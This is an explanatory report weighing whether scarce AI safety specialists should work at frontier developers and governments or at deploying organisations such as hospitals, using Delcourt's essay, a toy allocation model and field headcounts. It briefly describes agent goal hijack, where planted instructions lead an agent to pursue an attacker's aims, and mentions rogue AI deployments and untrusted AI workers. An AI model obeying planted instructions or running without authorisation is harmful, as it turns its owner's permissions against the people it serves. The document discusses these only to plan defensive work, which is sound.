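# Should scarce AI safety talent be concentrated at frontier developers and governments or spread across the organisations that deploy AI?

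## The dispute and the terms it turns on

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models and a few governments test them, while many more organisations, such as banks, hospitals, utilities and software firms, use them. Safety specialists could work at any of these, and people in the field disagree about where specialists do the most good.

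A security engineer with ten years' experience, several of them in AI, might have three job offers and be able to accept only one. A company that trains large models wants her to protect its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and to secure the machines the models run on. A government institute wants her to test new models for dangerous abilities. A hospital group wants her to oversee the AI tools that help its staff rank patients by urgency, diagnose them and plan their discharge. There she would check whether the tools serve some groups of patients worse than others, report faults to the manufacturers, and make sure that a human actually reviews the decisions that the manual describes as human-reviewed.

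A commenter in the online community of BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, argued that people with safety experience should aim for jobs at AI companies and turn down roles leading AI adoption at other firms. *The Factory-Gate Fallacy*, an essay by Emile Delcourt, disputes that advice. It was published in mid-2026 on LessWrong, a forum long used to debate the risks of AI. Delcourt describes himself as a cybersecurity professional and leads a theme on securing AI agents at OWASP, a software security organisation. He shared the commenter's intuition a few years earlier, and he acknowledges that his cybersecurity career now biases him the other way.

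### Delcourt's case and the objection to it

Delcourt's central claim in *The Factory-Gate Fallacy* is that every organisation that adopts AI, or operates among others that have, needs people directly responsible for AI safety and security. It follows, Delcourt argues, that the transition to widespread use cannot be safe if this competence is kept exclusively at the organisations that research and build AI. The word "exclusively" matters because few people on the other side would defend so extreme a policy.

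The fallacy in Delcourt's title is the belief that safety work is finished where the model is built. As he reconstructs the reasoning, the most capable models are the dangerous ones and a handful of companies build them, so the people who understand the danger should mostly work at those companies, since everyone else only sends requests to the finished product. He answers that safety "is a relationship between a system and the messy world it runs in", and that much of that world is out of the developer's sight. One of his examples is agent goal hijack, an attack on an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email or a database). The attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent then pursues the attacker's aim with whatever permissions its owner gave it, so a model without tools or permissions can't be attacked this way.

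Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the point before him in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, looking at a model alone cannot settle questions of safety, because so much depends on the setting in which people use it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted much of this but objected to the blanket statement. It argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that it takes skill to tell which. Goal hijack fits the reply rather well, because the hospital can restrict the agent's access and the developer can train the model to resist planted instructions.

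AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* criticises a common approach to AI policy that assumes safety failures do most of their harm after a model is released, and so relies on observing how the finished model behaves. Delcourt makes a similar assumption when he writes that most of the relevant hazards do not yet exist at the developer. If a model could do grave damage before any outside customer had used it, hospital staff could not help, however competent they were.

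Delcourt lists six objections to his own view. The fifth, which is the subject here, is that if timelines are short and the decisive events happen at "a few labs and governments", distributed competency may be "a misallocation of scarce talent". (By "labs" he means the companies that train the leading models.) On timelines, he replies that haste strengthens his case, since organisations in a hurry hand decisions to AI faster than they learn to supervise it. But the objection combines several claims, and most of its terms need defining before anyone can test them.

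### Developers, providers and deployers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *deploying organisation*, or *deployer*, uses AI in its own work or products but did not train the underlying model. The hospital group is a deployer, and so is a software firm that sells a product built on another company's model.

The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line in law between a provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, who uses one under their own authority. As Delcourt explains, the Act classes a use as high-risk according to its purpose and context, and its list includes credit scoring, medical triage, hiring and the running of critical infrastructure. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor its operation, check that the input data are relevant,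 keep logs and have competent people oversee the system. A deployer can meet all these duties without access to the model's internals.

The distinction between developers and deployers used here differs from the legal one in one case. Under Article 25, a deployer or reseller takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. A bank that builds a loan-scoring tool on a frontier developer's general model may therefore count as a provider in law. For the question of where safety staff should work, it still belongs with the deployers because it has not trained a frontier model.

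### Competence, talent and decisive events

The scope of "safety" is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the simplest account, that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that this account is in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Reserving "safety" for the prevention of global catastrophe would partly decide the engineer's case in advance, because the hospital job would then hardly count as safety work. This report therefore defines *safety competence* broadly, as the ability to find, judge and reduce the ways an AI system can cause harm, including security against attackers.

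Delcourt counts a mixed set of skills as AI safety talent. They include designing tests, monitoring systems in use, analysing hazards and responding to incidents, along with the security work of defending against planted instructions and limiting what an agent may do. He also includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. This requires the model's weights, saved stages of the training run and a great deal of computing power, most of which the frontier developers hold. The skills do not transfer easily. Delcourt points out that a team that is excellent at protecting networks may have no idea how to find out whether a triage model disadvantages one class of patients.

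*Safety talent* means people who have safety competence or could acquire it soon. The pool is therefore much larger than the current set of specialists. It includes, for example, a hospital risk officer who could learn the work in a year.

A *decisive event* is one that largely settles whether advanced AI leads to an irreversible catastrophe. A triage tool that misjudges patients may kill people, but its failure is not decisive because the hospital can still withdraw it. The theft of a very dangerous model's weights might be decisive because the owner cannot recall the copies. *Short timelines* is the view that AI able to automate AI research will arrive within a few years.

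*Concentration* is the policy of placing most safety talent at frontier developers, in governments and at the evaluators who work with them. *Distribution* is the policy of placing it in many of the organisations that deploy AI. An *independent evaluator* is a body outside the developers that tests models or audits developers' safety practice, such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Delcourt groups METR and similar research organisations with the developers, so the fact that some experts work outside the companies does not answer his argument. His fifth objection adds governments to that group, although he says little about what an expert could do in government.

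The *marginal value* of a post is the reduction in expected harm (each possible harm weighted by its probability) from adding one more person to those already working there. A *misallocation* is a placement of people in which moving someone elsewhere would lower total expected harm. This definition favours neither side of the dispute, because either concentrating experts at developers or spreading them across deployers such as hospitals could be a misallocation. *Rivalry* means that placing a person in one organisation takes them away from another that would otherwise have had them.

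### Three claims that people run together

Much of the heat in this dispute comes from treating three different claims as one.

The mildest claim is that deployers need some safety competence, meaning at least one person who can tell when an AI tool is going wrong and has the authority to stop it. Hardly anyone denies this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, calls the security of AI agents a shared responsibility of developers, deployers and users. Delcourt himself remarks that even the case for concentration never includes the claim that deployers need no competence at all.

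It is a bigger step to say that deployers need specialists, people for whom AI safety is the main job. Delcourt's central claim sounds like a demand for one in every organisation, but the staffing ladder he proposes is gentler:

| People the system reaches each week | Staffing Delcourt proposes |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a thousand | One part-time owner who can halt the system, with named access to a second reviewer |
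| Thousands to a million | A named function with full-time staff in proportion to its scale |
| More than a million, or any critical infrastructure | An owner, a separate validator and an internal audit, each independent of the others |

On this scale, a small clinic that uses one AI tool to draft letters would need only a part-time employee and a phone number to call for help, while the hospital group would need dedicated staff.

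The third claim is that the next scarce specialist should go to a deployer rather than a developer or a government. Only this claim contradicts the case for concentration. A person could believe that every hospital needs somebody competent, and that a large group needs a specialist, and still tell the engineer to take the developer's offer, perhaps because the hospital could train one of its own risk staff while the developer could not find another like her. Delcourt recognises that the third claim doesn't follow from the other two. He writes that the case for concentration amounts to the claim that the marginal deep specialist does more good at a developer, and that the open question is where "a few hundred frontier specialists" should work.

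Both sides treat evidence for one claim as if it established another. An advocate of distribution shows that organisations without competent staff run into trouble with AI, and concludes that the engineer should join one. Delcourt's comparison with aviation, banking and other mature industries encourages this inference, though it most directly supports the claim that operators need competent people of some sort. An advocate of concentration shows that the engineer's skills are worth more at a developer, then argues as though hospitals could manage without any competent staff.

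### The misallocation argument

With the terms fixed, the objection becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Safety talent is scarce: there are fewer such people than there are posts in which they would do substantial good.
2. Decisive events concentrate at a few frontier developers and governments.
3. One more safety person at those places lowers expected harm by more than one more person elsewhere.
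4. Deployers would draw on the same people whom the developers and governments would otherwise have had.

The conclusion is that spreading safety talent across deployers is a misallocation.

The second premise supports the third but does not imply it. If every decisive event will happen inside three companies, but their executives overrule safety staff whenever money is at stake, the second premise is true but the third is false, because one more person on the staff changes little. The third premise can also have support that does not depend on the second. A developer that repairs a fault in a model repairs it for all its customers at once, which would be a reason to want good people there even if no decisive event occurred.

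Filling a less valuable post leaves a more valuable one empty only if the first and fourth premises hold. If there were plenty of capable people, the developer and the hospital could both fill their posts, and it would not matter which post was worth more. If hospitals trained their own risk officers, they would not take anyone whom a frontier developer was about to hire. Rivalry holds almost by definition for the engineer with three offers, because all three employers want her and only one can have her. Her case does not show that rivalry holds for most of the people a distribution programme would employ.

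A version of the fourth premise predates the dispute over deployers. The post *There should be more AI safety orgs* discussed the worry that new safety organisations "might lock up great talent" that could then no longer contribute at the frontier developers. It answered that people remain free to move, and that the large developers could probably hire away anyone they wanted because they can offer more money, status, computing power and mentorship.

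Delcourt disputes the first premise, arguing that the shortage is of funded posts, not people. He doesn't explicitly address the fourth premise, but if he is right about the first, much of the fourth is also wrong. He also suggests that existing risk and compliance teams are a good place to start building the new competence. Few members of those teams would probably have gone to a frontier developer.

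He is divided on the second premise. He expects much of the danger to build up inside ordinary institutions as they hand over more and more decisions to AI, and he stresses that failures can spread between organisations that share models and suppliers. But he accepts that developers' controls have to be the binding ones for capabilities that would help someone kill large numbers of people, for example with biological weapons, because nothing a deployer did afterwards could repair the loss.

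Delcourt accepts the third premise for some skills but not others. He agrees that mechanistic interpretability gives a specialist more leverage close to the model, but he thinks most other safety and security work has to happen close to where people use AI. The engineer has offers of both kinds. One is in protecting model weights, a field where Delcourt estimates that perhaps a few dozen people do fundamental work, and he grants that such scarcity is a reason for concentration. The other is the hospital job, which is among those he most wants somebody to take.

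## How to tell whether talent is misallocated

A staffing plan avoids misallocation, as defined here, if moving one person to a different post would never lower total expected harm. Suppose the security engineer with three offers joins the developer. Her choice meets this test if she prevents at least as much expected harm there as she would have at the hospital group or the government institute.

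Where a safety engineer should work depends on how much risk one more person would remove there. Much of the argument for concentration is instead about how much harm could start at each place. Most of the risk may well be at the frontier developers, but safety work usually has diminishing returns. The first few security engineers at a developer fix the worst vulnerabilities, and the three-hundredth works on the less serious ones that remain. A hospital group with no specialist might gain more from its first than the developer gains from its three-hundredth, even if the developer is far more dangerous.

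A poor allocation can pass this test because the test only considers moving one person at a time. If safety work at an organisation needs a team of ten before it achieves anything, moving one person there does no good, but moving ten might do a great deal. One-person moves reliably lead to the best allocation only where each extra person at a place adds less than the one before.

### A worked example

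A small calculation shows how the total harm and the value of the next person come apart. All the numbers in it are invented. There are two sites, the frontier developers taken together and the deployers taken together. For each site, W is the expected harm that safety staff there could work on, measured before any of them start, and the two values of W add up to 100. The number of staff at the site is n, and k is the number of staff it takes to halve the harm. Then:

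harm left at a site = W / (1 + n/k)

When n equals k, half the harm is left. Twice as many staff leave a third of it and three times as many leave a quarter, so returns diminish. The slope of this curve gives the harm that the next person removes:

harm removed by the next person ≈ (W/k) / (1 + n/k)²

Suppose developers account for nine tenths of the harm, so W is 90 for them and 10 for deployers. Suppose also that halving the harm takes 200 people at developers (k = 200) but 2,000 at deployers (k = 2,000), because there are so many deployers and a specialist at one hospital does little for the others. The first person at a developer removes 90/200, or 0.45 units of harm, and the first at a deployer removes 10/2,000, or 0.005. The person at the developer therefore removes ninety times as much harm, with a factor of nine coming from the difference in W and a factor of ten from the difference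 in k.

As developers hire, their advantage shrinks, and it disappears when (1 + n/200)² reaches 90, at about 1,700 people. Any pool smaller than that should go entirely to developers. In a pool of 1,000, even the last person hired removes about two and a half times as much harm at a developer as they would at a deployer.

If the nine-to-one difference in harm remains but 200 people can halve the harm at either site, the developers' advantage disappears when (1 + n/200)² reaches 9, at 400 people. The 401st person should go to a deployer, even though developers started with 90% of the harm. Similarly, showing that most of the harm is at deployers isn't enough to justify sending people there first. If W is 30 for developers and 70 for deployers, and k is again 200 and 2,000 respectively, the first 214 or so people should still go to developers.

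When the pool is big enough for both sites to get someone, the best split is the one where the next person would remove the same amount of harm at either site. Setting the two expressions equal shows that k + n at each site must be proportional to the square root of W × k. With W at 60 for developers and 40 for deployers, those square roots are about 110 and 283. The two values of k + n must add up to 3,200 (the pool of 1,000 plus the k values of 200 and 2,000), so the developers' value is about 893. Subtracting their k of 200 gives developers 693 staff and leaves 307 for deployers.

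| W, developers and deployers | k, developers and deployers | Best split of 1,000 people | Harm left | Harm left with all 1,000 at developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 200 and 2,000 | 1,000 and 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 60 and 40 | 200 and 2,000 | 693 and 307 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| 90 and 10 | 200 and 500 | 913 and 87 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| 30 and 70 | 200 and 2,000 | 349 and 651 | 63.7 | 75.0 |

The third row is based on *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, a later version of Delcourt's essay, which argues that the only organisations using AI that need safety staff are those whose products or services reach hundreds of thousands of people a year. With fewer organisations to cover, k for deployers might fall from 2,000 to 500, and the first deployer post would become worthwhile after about 750 people have gone to developers. This assumes that these large deployers account for all 10 units of deployment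 harm. If they account for only five, the first deployer post becomes worthwhile only after about 1,140 people have gone to developers, so a pool of 1,000 would again go entirely to developers.

The last two columns show the harm left by sending everybody to one side. In the second row, sending everybody to developers is a misallocation by the test, yet it leaves only 4% more harm than the best split. Sending everybody to deployers would leave almost 87 units of harm. On these numbers, too much concentration is a much less harmful mistake than too much distribution, but that is mostly because I assumed a tenfold difference in k at the start.

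### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured W or k for either site. The nearest thing to an estimate of W is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert judgement over several rounds. For 18 of the 24 risks they rated, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, so a purely financial disaster could qualify without being decisive.

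The experts also judged which groups are most vulnerable to the risks and which are most responsible for addressing them. These are often different groups. In aviation, for example, passengers are in danger, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent the crash. An organisation's W has to count the harm it could prevent, wherever the victims are. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital, the harm belongs in the developer's W, because only the developer's security staff could have stopped the theft. Ratings of responsibility are therefore closer to W than ratings of vulnerability, but neither gives a figure such as 90 or 60.

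There is even less evidence about k. A researcher could compare hospitals that have AI safety staff with hospitals that don't, but the staffed hospitals might report more faults simply because someone is looking for them. There are too few developers to compare, and the worst outcomes haven't happened.

The shape of the curve is also a guess. If each additional 200 people halved the remaining harm at developers, and each additional 2,000 halved it at deployers, returns would diminish faster. In the first row of the table, the first deployer post would then be worthwhile after about 1,300 people instead of 1,700. The formula treats people as interchangeable, but their skills transfer poorly, so moving the engineer to the hospital could achieve much less than the average hospital hire would.

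Advocates of distribution therefore need to show both that deployment causes serious harm and that a modest number of specialists could reduce it. Advocates of concentration have the same burden at the developers, where a large W does not support their case if k is enormous.

### When harm needs two failures

The calculation so far adds up separate harms, but many accidents happen only if both the developer's and the deployer's safeguards fail. In a goal hijack at a hospital, for example, patients' records are lost only if the model obeys the planted instructions and the hospital has allowed the agent to delete them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) gives the real example of the Australian Public Service, which uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product that runs on OpenAI's models. The paper argues that weaknesses in OpenAI's safety policies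 make extra safeguards necessary wherever people use those models.

Let a be the probability that the developer's safeguard fails when no staff work on it, b the same for the deployer's, and L the loss if both fail. With the same curve as before:

expected harm = L × a / (1 + n₁/k₁) × b / (1 + n₂/k₂)

Here n₁ and k₁ refer to developers, and n₂ and k₂ to deployers. L, a and b multiply the whole expression, so they affect the amount of harm but not which split of staff minimises it. Harm is smallest when (k₁ + n₁) × (k₂ + n₂) is largest. The two brackets have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. People should therefore go to the site with the smaller k until k + n is the same at both.

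If k is 200 for developers and 2,000 for deployers, developers should get the first 1,800 people, so a pool of 1,000 again all goes to them. If k for deployers is 500 instead, the best split is 650 people at developers and 350 at deployers. That leaves about 14% of the original harm, compared with 17% if all 1,000 join developers. When the harms were separate, the best split for the same values of k put only 87 people at deployers. The best split is the same whether the developer's safeguard initially fails half the time or one time in a thousand.

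*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) reaches the general principle without assuming any particular curve. It describes three layers of defence, in which prevention stops a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three halves p, so the paper concludes that we should ask which one can be halved the most times for a given amount of money. The calculation above uses k to answer that question.

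Starting probabilities can still matter, however, because they can affect k. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a small one. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, a global catastrophe is very likely and there may be little anyone can do to contain it, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. Some AI risks look similar from a deployer's point of view. If someone uses a stolen model to make a biological weapon, a hospital's AI safety officer has almost no chance of stopping them, and no realistic number of such officers would halve the chance of failure. When k₂ is that large, all the talent should go to the first layer. Delcourt's concession about weapons of mass killing amounts to the same thing.

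Defence in depth is an argument for distributing talent if the budget is big enough. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that it tends to be best to fund every layer only when one can spend "relatively much in total", because a small budget runs out before the best layer has run out of easy improvements. Whether 1,000 specialists are enough depends on k, the number needed to halve the failures at deployers. They are plenty if k is 500 and too few if it is 2,000.

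The paper also leaves out interactions between layers, which could matter a good deal. If a developer trains its model to resist crude attacks, the attacks that still reach a hospital are mostly subtle, so the hospital's safeguard fails on a larger share of them. Hospital managers may also take less care because they assume the developer has dealt with the problem. But faults that a hospital reports can help the developer repair the model for everyone. The first two effects reduce the value of a developer post and the last raises the value of a deployer post, but nobody knows how large any of them is.

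### When the least careful organisation sets the risk

Treating all developers as one site hides a further question, which is how the efforts of different developers combine. Economists have studied this with public goods, goods such as flood protection that a whole community shares. Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied them to computer systems that depend on the work of many programmers and administrators. Varian explains them with the defence of a city:

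- **Summation**, which Varian calls total effort: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work.
- **Weakest link**: the wall varies in height, and the attackers come over at the lowest point.
- **Best shot**: the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

In Varian's analysis, each builder weighs the benefit of a safe city against the cost of their own work. Under summation, the builder with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the builder with the lowest ratio determines how safe the city is, because nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch of wall. Adding builders whose costs vary makes the city safer under summation but less safe under the weakest-link rule, since each newcomer might have the lowest ratio yet.

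Some dangers from frontier AI plausibly follow the weakest-link rule. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* observes that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other companies might release dangerous capabilities. Theft is another example, because if several developers hold similarly powerful models, a thief can choose the developer with the poorest security. Kovenock and Roberson, who study attacks on networks of targets, illustrate the attacker's advantage with the IRA's statement "We only have to be lucky once," which it made after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher.

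Suppose three developers have 600, 300 and 100 safety staff, and the risk depends only on the least careful one, which is the third. The harm would be 90 units if that developer had no safety staff, and its 100 people halve it to 45. Hiring another thousand people at the first developer would not reduce the harm. Moving 100 people from the first to the third would cut it to 30, and dividing the existing 1,000 equally would cut it to about 21. In this case, concentrating safety staff at the most careful developer misallocates them, even though they all work at the frontier. If safety people already crowd into Anthropic, as some in the field believe, the case for concentrating talent at frontier developers is not by itself a reason for the next person to join Anthropic.

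The real situation is probably a mixture of summation and the weakest-link rule, since a careful developer also prevents accidents with its own models. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described such mixtures by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Summation gives every contribution a weight of one, while the weakest-link rule gives the smallest a weight of one and the rest zero. Under a mixture, extra effort at the careful developer helps, but less than the same effort at the careless one.

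A company is usually careless for a reason, though. Its managers may not want safety staff, or may hire the engineer in place of someone they would have employed anyway, and then her move achieves nothing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. Varian's remedy for the weakest-link case is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls short of it pays for the failure. If that is the only way to make a careless developer improve, the engineer might do more good helping a government write and enforce the standard than working at any of the three companies.

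*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models another way that efforts combine, using an earlier race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Several firms compete to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. Every firm is tempted to cut safety in order to win, which pushes its rivals to do the same. In a race like this, safety staff are worth most at the firms most likely to win, and a very careful developer that falls behind contributes little.

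The best-shot case favours concentrating talent at a single developer. If the greatest need is a method for making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and every developer could copy it once it exists, one success is enough. It then makes sense to put the best researchers where they have the most computing power and the best colleagues. But the other developers still have to adopt the method, and if adopting it is expensive, the overall risk may again depend on the least careful developer.

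The same three cases apply among deployers. Ordinary harms mostly add up, so a specialist who improves one hospital's triage tool helps that hospital's patients whatever the other hospitals do. If a failure at one deployer could spread to all the others, the thousands of deployers would form a weakest-link system. Placing specialists at a few dozen of them would barely help, because an attacker could target one of the rest. Basic competence at every deployer, or better safeguards at the developers whose models they share, would then make more sense than sending scarce specialists to a few deployers.

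Deployers can partly protect themselves from the weakest among them. The usual example of the weakest-link rule is Hirshleifer's low-lying island, where each resident builds a dyke along their own shore and the sea floods everyone over the lowest one. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out that a worried resident can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side facing the neighbour. Similarly, a hospital can restrict what its AI agents may do and check whatever arrives from its suppliers. Separate protection takes more work. On a square island with two residents, Brooks counts five lengths of dyke if they build separately and four if they build together.

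## Whether safety talent is scarce, and whether deployers would take it from developers

The first and fourth premises of the misallocation argument, that safety talent is scarce and that deployers would take it from developers, are truer of some jobs than of others. Senior researchers and experienced security engineers are hard to find, and several employers compete for them. The risk officers and privacy lawyers who do much of the safety work at deployers were unlikely to join a frontier developer anyway.

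### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the fullest public count, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 were doing technical work, such as testing models or studying their internals, and 500 were in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400 in total.

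McAleese listed every organisation he could find, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. For the big developers he relied partly on their published research, and estimated 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Commenters thought these figures were low, and one put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had repeatedly raised his figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher than his. McAleese replied that some of the revision came from a simpler model, which assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff.

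The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses academics who do similar research under another name. It also leaves out the developers' security engineers, because McAleese counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. It includes no hospitals, banks or utilities. The security engineer with three job offers would be counted only if she joined the government institute. Some of the figures are also too high. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese credited with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

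A wider definition gives a much larger number for the developers. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four of them how many safety staff they had, and they declined to answer. She then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searches public sources such as LinkedIn. Her column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure.

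Glass.ai counted security work and efforts to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It even included people on temporary fellowships and members of the public who report faults for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still told Olson that the numbers were too low, though none gave a corrected figure. Anthropic said its safety work is spread across its main teams, which makes it hard for outsiders to count.

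There seems to be no newer count of the whole field. In an April 2026 review of AI safety hiring, the author reported looking for a reliable 2026 estimate and not finding one. If the growth rates McAleese measured have continued (21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest), the total would have reached roughly 1,400 by September 2026.

However, whether a small field is short of people also depends on how many jobs there are in which people would do substantial good.

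### Posts or people

Delcourt argues that the shortage is of funded posts, citing the number of applicants that the main training programmes turn away. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.5%, and SPAR, a part-time programme, about 15%. He reasons that if these programmes have no room for most of the motivated people who apply, the limit must be the number of places rather than the supply of people who could do the work.

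Low acceptance rates at AI safety programmes don't prove that talent is plentiful. Nobody has shown that the rejected applicants could do the work, and wanting to do it is weak evidence that they can. Acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people miss out, because the same person can apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places, every programme accepts only 3% of its applicants, but together they have room for 30% of them.

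A milder version of his claim is more plausible. The April 2026 review found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that readers can spend very little time on each application, so some capable applicants must lose out by chance. One hiring manager in the field reported routinely finding at least 20 people in a round who looked ready for the next stage. But applicants can look stronger than they are. When another organisation had applicants try the actual work, some with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly.

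The review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This is a problem for Delcourt, because funding more places won't help a programme that already leaves some empty, unless its standards are too high. Even so, the review's author expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the entire field. These people have already passed a harsh selection, so if the field lacked only promising beginners, they would fill its vacancies quickly. Yet some posts stay open for months.

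MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, looked for the reason in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. It found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. This makes it hard for juniors to get the experience they need to become senior.

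Money alone doesn't solve this. If a senior researcher can supervise four juniors, a funder who wants to create 40 junior posts must also find ten senior researchers, and they already have jobs. Delcourt is right that there are more promising juniors than posts for them, but part of the reason is a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. In support of his view, MATS Research also found larger organisations that had the capacity to grow but lacked posts because of internal limits on headcount.

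The interviews yielded impressions rather than numbers, and few of them concerned governance. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring, but no obvious interest in the finding about senior staff. The April review agreed that senior researchers are scarce, but its author warned that much of her information came from MATS, so the review is not really independent evidence.

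The review names other shortages too. Governments and policy organisations have trouble finding people who understand both the technology and how officials make policy. Senior operations managers are scarce, and without one an organisation may be unable to take on more researchers. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide on AI safety grants. The number of applicants to a research fellowship is a poor measure of how many people could fill these posts.

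A deployer takes more from the rest of the field by hiring a senior researcher than by hiring a junior one. If a bank hires a junior who has just finished a fellowship, another graduate can probably take the research post they would have filled. If it hires a senior researcher who supervises four juniors, the field loses her supervision as well as her own work. A deployer should therefore prefer the junior, provided it has someone who can supervise them. A bank's head of risk can explain how the bank makes loans and what its regulator expects, but may not be able to judge the junior's tests of an AI system.

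### How scarce security engineers are

Security engineers are also scarce. According to the April review, AI companies sought information security skills in almost half of the jobs they advertised on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, while very few programmes train people in AI security.

Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, estimated how few people work on the most neglected parts of it. Abbey Chaver works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, and picked out five problems:

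- protecting models and the secrets of how they work from theft and tampering;
- controlling who can use dangerous capabilities;
- verifying what large computing centres are being used for;
- getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts;
- preventing and detecting rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs without authorisation.

About 120 people had contributed significantly to these, the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full-time. Chaver most wants mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, the largest cloud companies or national security, and people who know AI hardware and computing systems in depth.

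In this post, Delcourt argues that talent is scarce only for securing AI infrastructure, which takes rare specialists. He says that dealing with misuse, untrusted agents and rogue deployments mostly requires many practitioners in the organisations where the agents run, and that this work is short of investment rather than talent.

Chaver instead puts all of these problems on one shortlist, and the ones that Delcourt assigns to practitioners have the fewest contributors. Chaver estimates that 30 to 40 people work on protecting models from theft, but only 2 to 10 on controlling misuse, 5 to 15 on untrusted AI workers and 1 to 5 on rogue deployments. Much of the work on the last two would take place inside the developers, including watching their own AI systems for unauthorised actions. The better-staffed areas, which Chaver doesn't recommend as a top priority, are testing AI systems by attacking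 them, measuring their hacking abilities and securing critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure alone has 150 to 200 contributors.

These estimates are rough. Chaver describes the investigation as relatively shallow and says it probably missed work that isn't public, which could be a lot at a frontier developer.

Delcourt may still be right about everyday deployments. A hospital that connects an AI agent to its patient records has to decide what the agent may read, change and delete, and a good IT security team can probably learn to do this. But this argument is Delcourt's own, and Chaver's figures do not support it. Chaver expects a few technical organisations to develop solutions that others then adopt, either by buying them or because a standard or law requires it. If that works, the hospital needs someone who can choose and run the product, and an engineer able to design it does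 more good elsewhere.

### Who does the work at deployers

Deployers have already begun to assign people to this kind of work. The best evidence is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, produced by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance (an organisation's internal rules and checks on its use of AI). In its survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries, 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, and the share was over 85% among those that already used AI.

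About half of the people responsible for AI governance worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, and most had not come from AI research. An earlier survey, cited in IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, found that more than half of those designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of their privacy programmes. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on responsibilities beyond their existing job.

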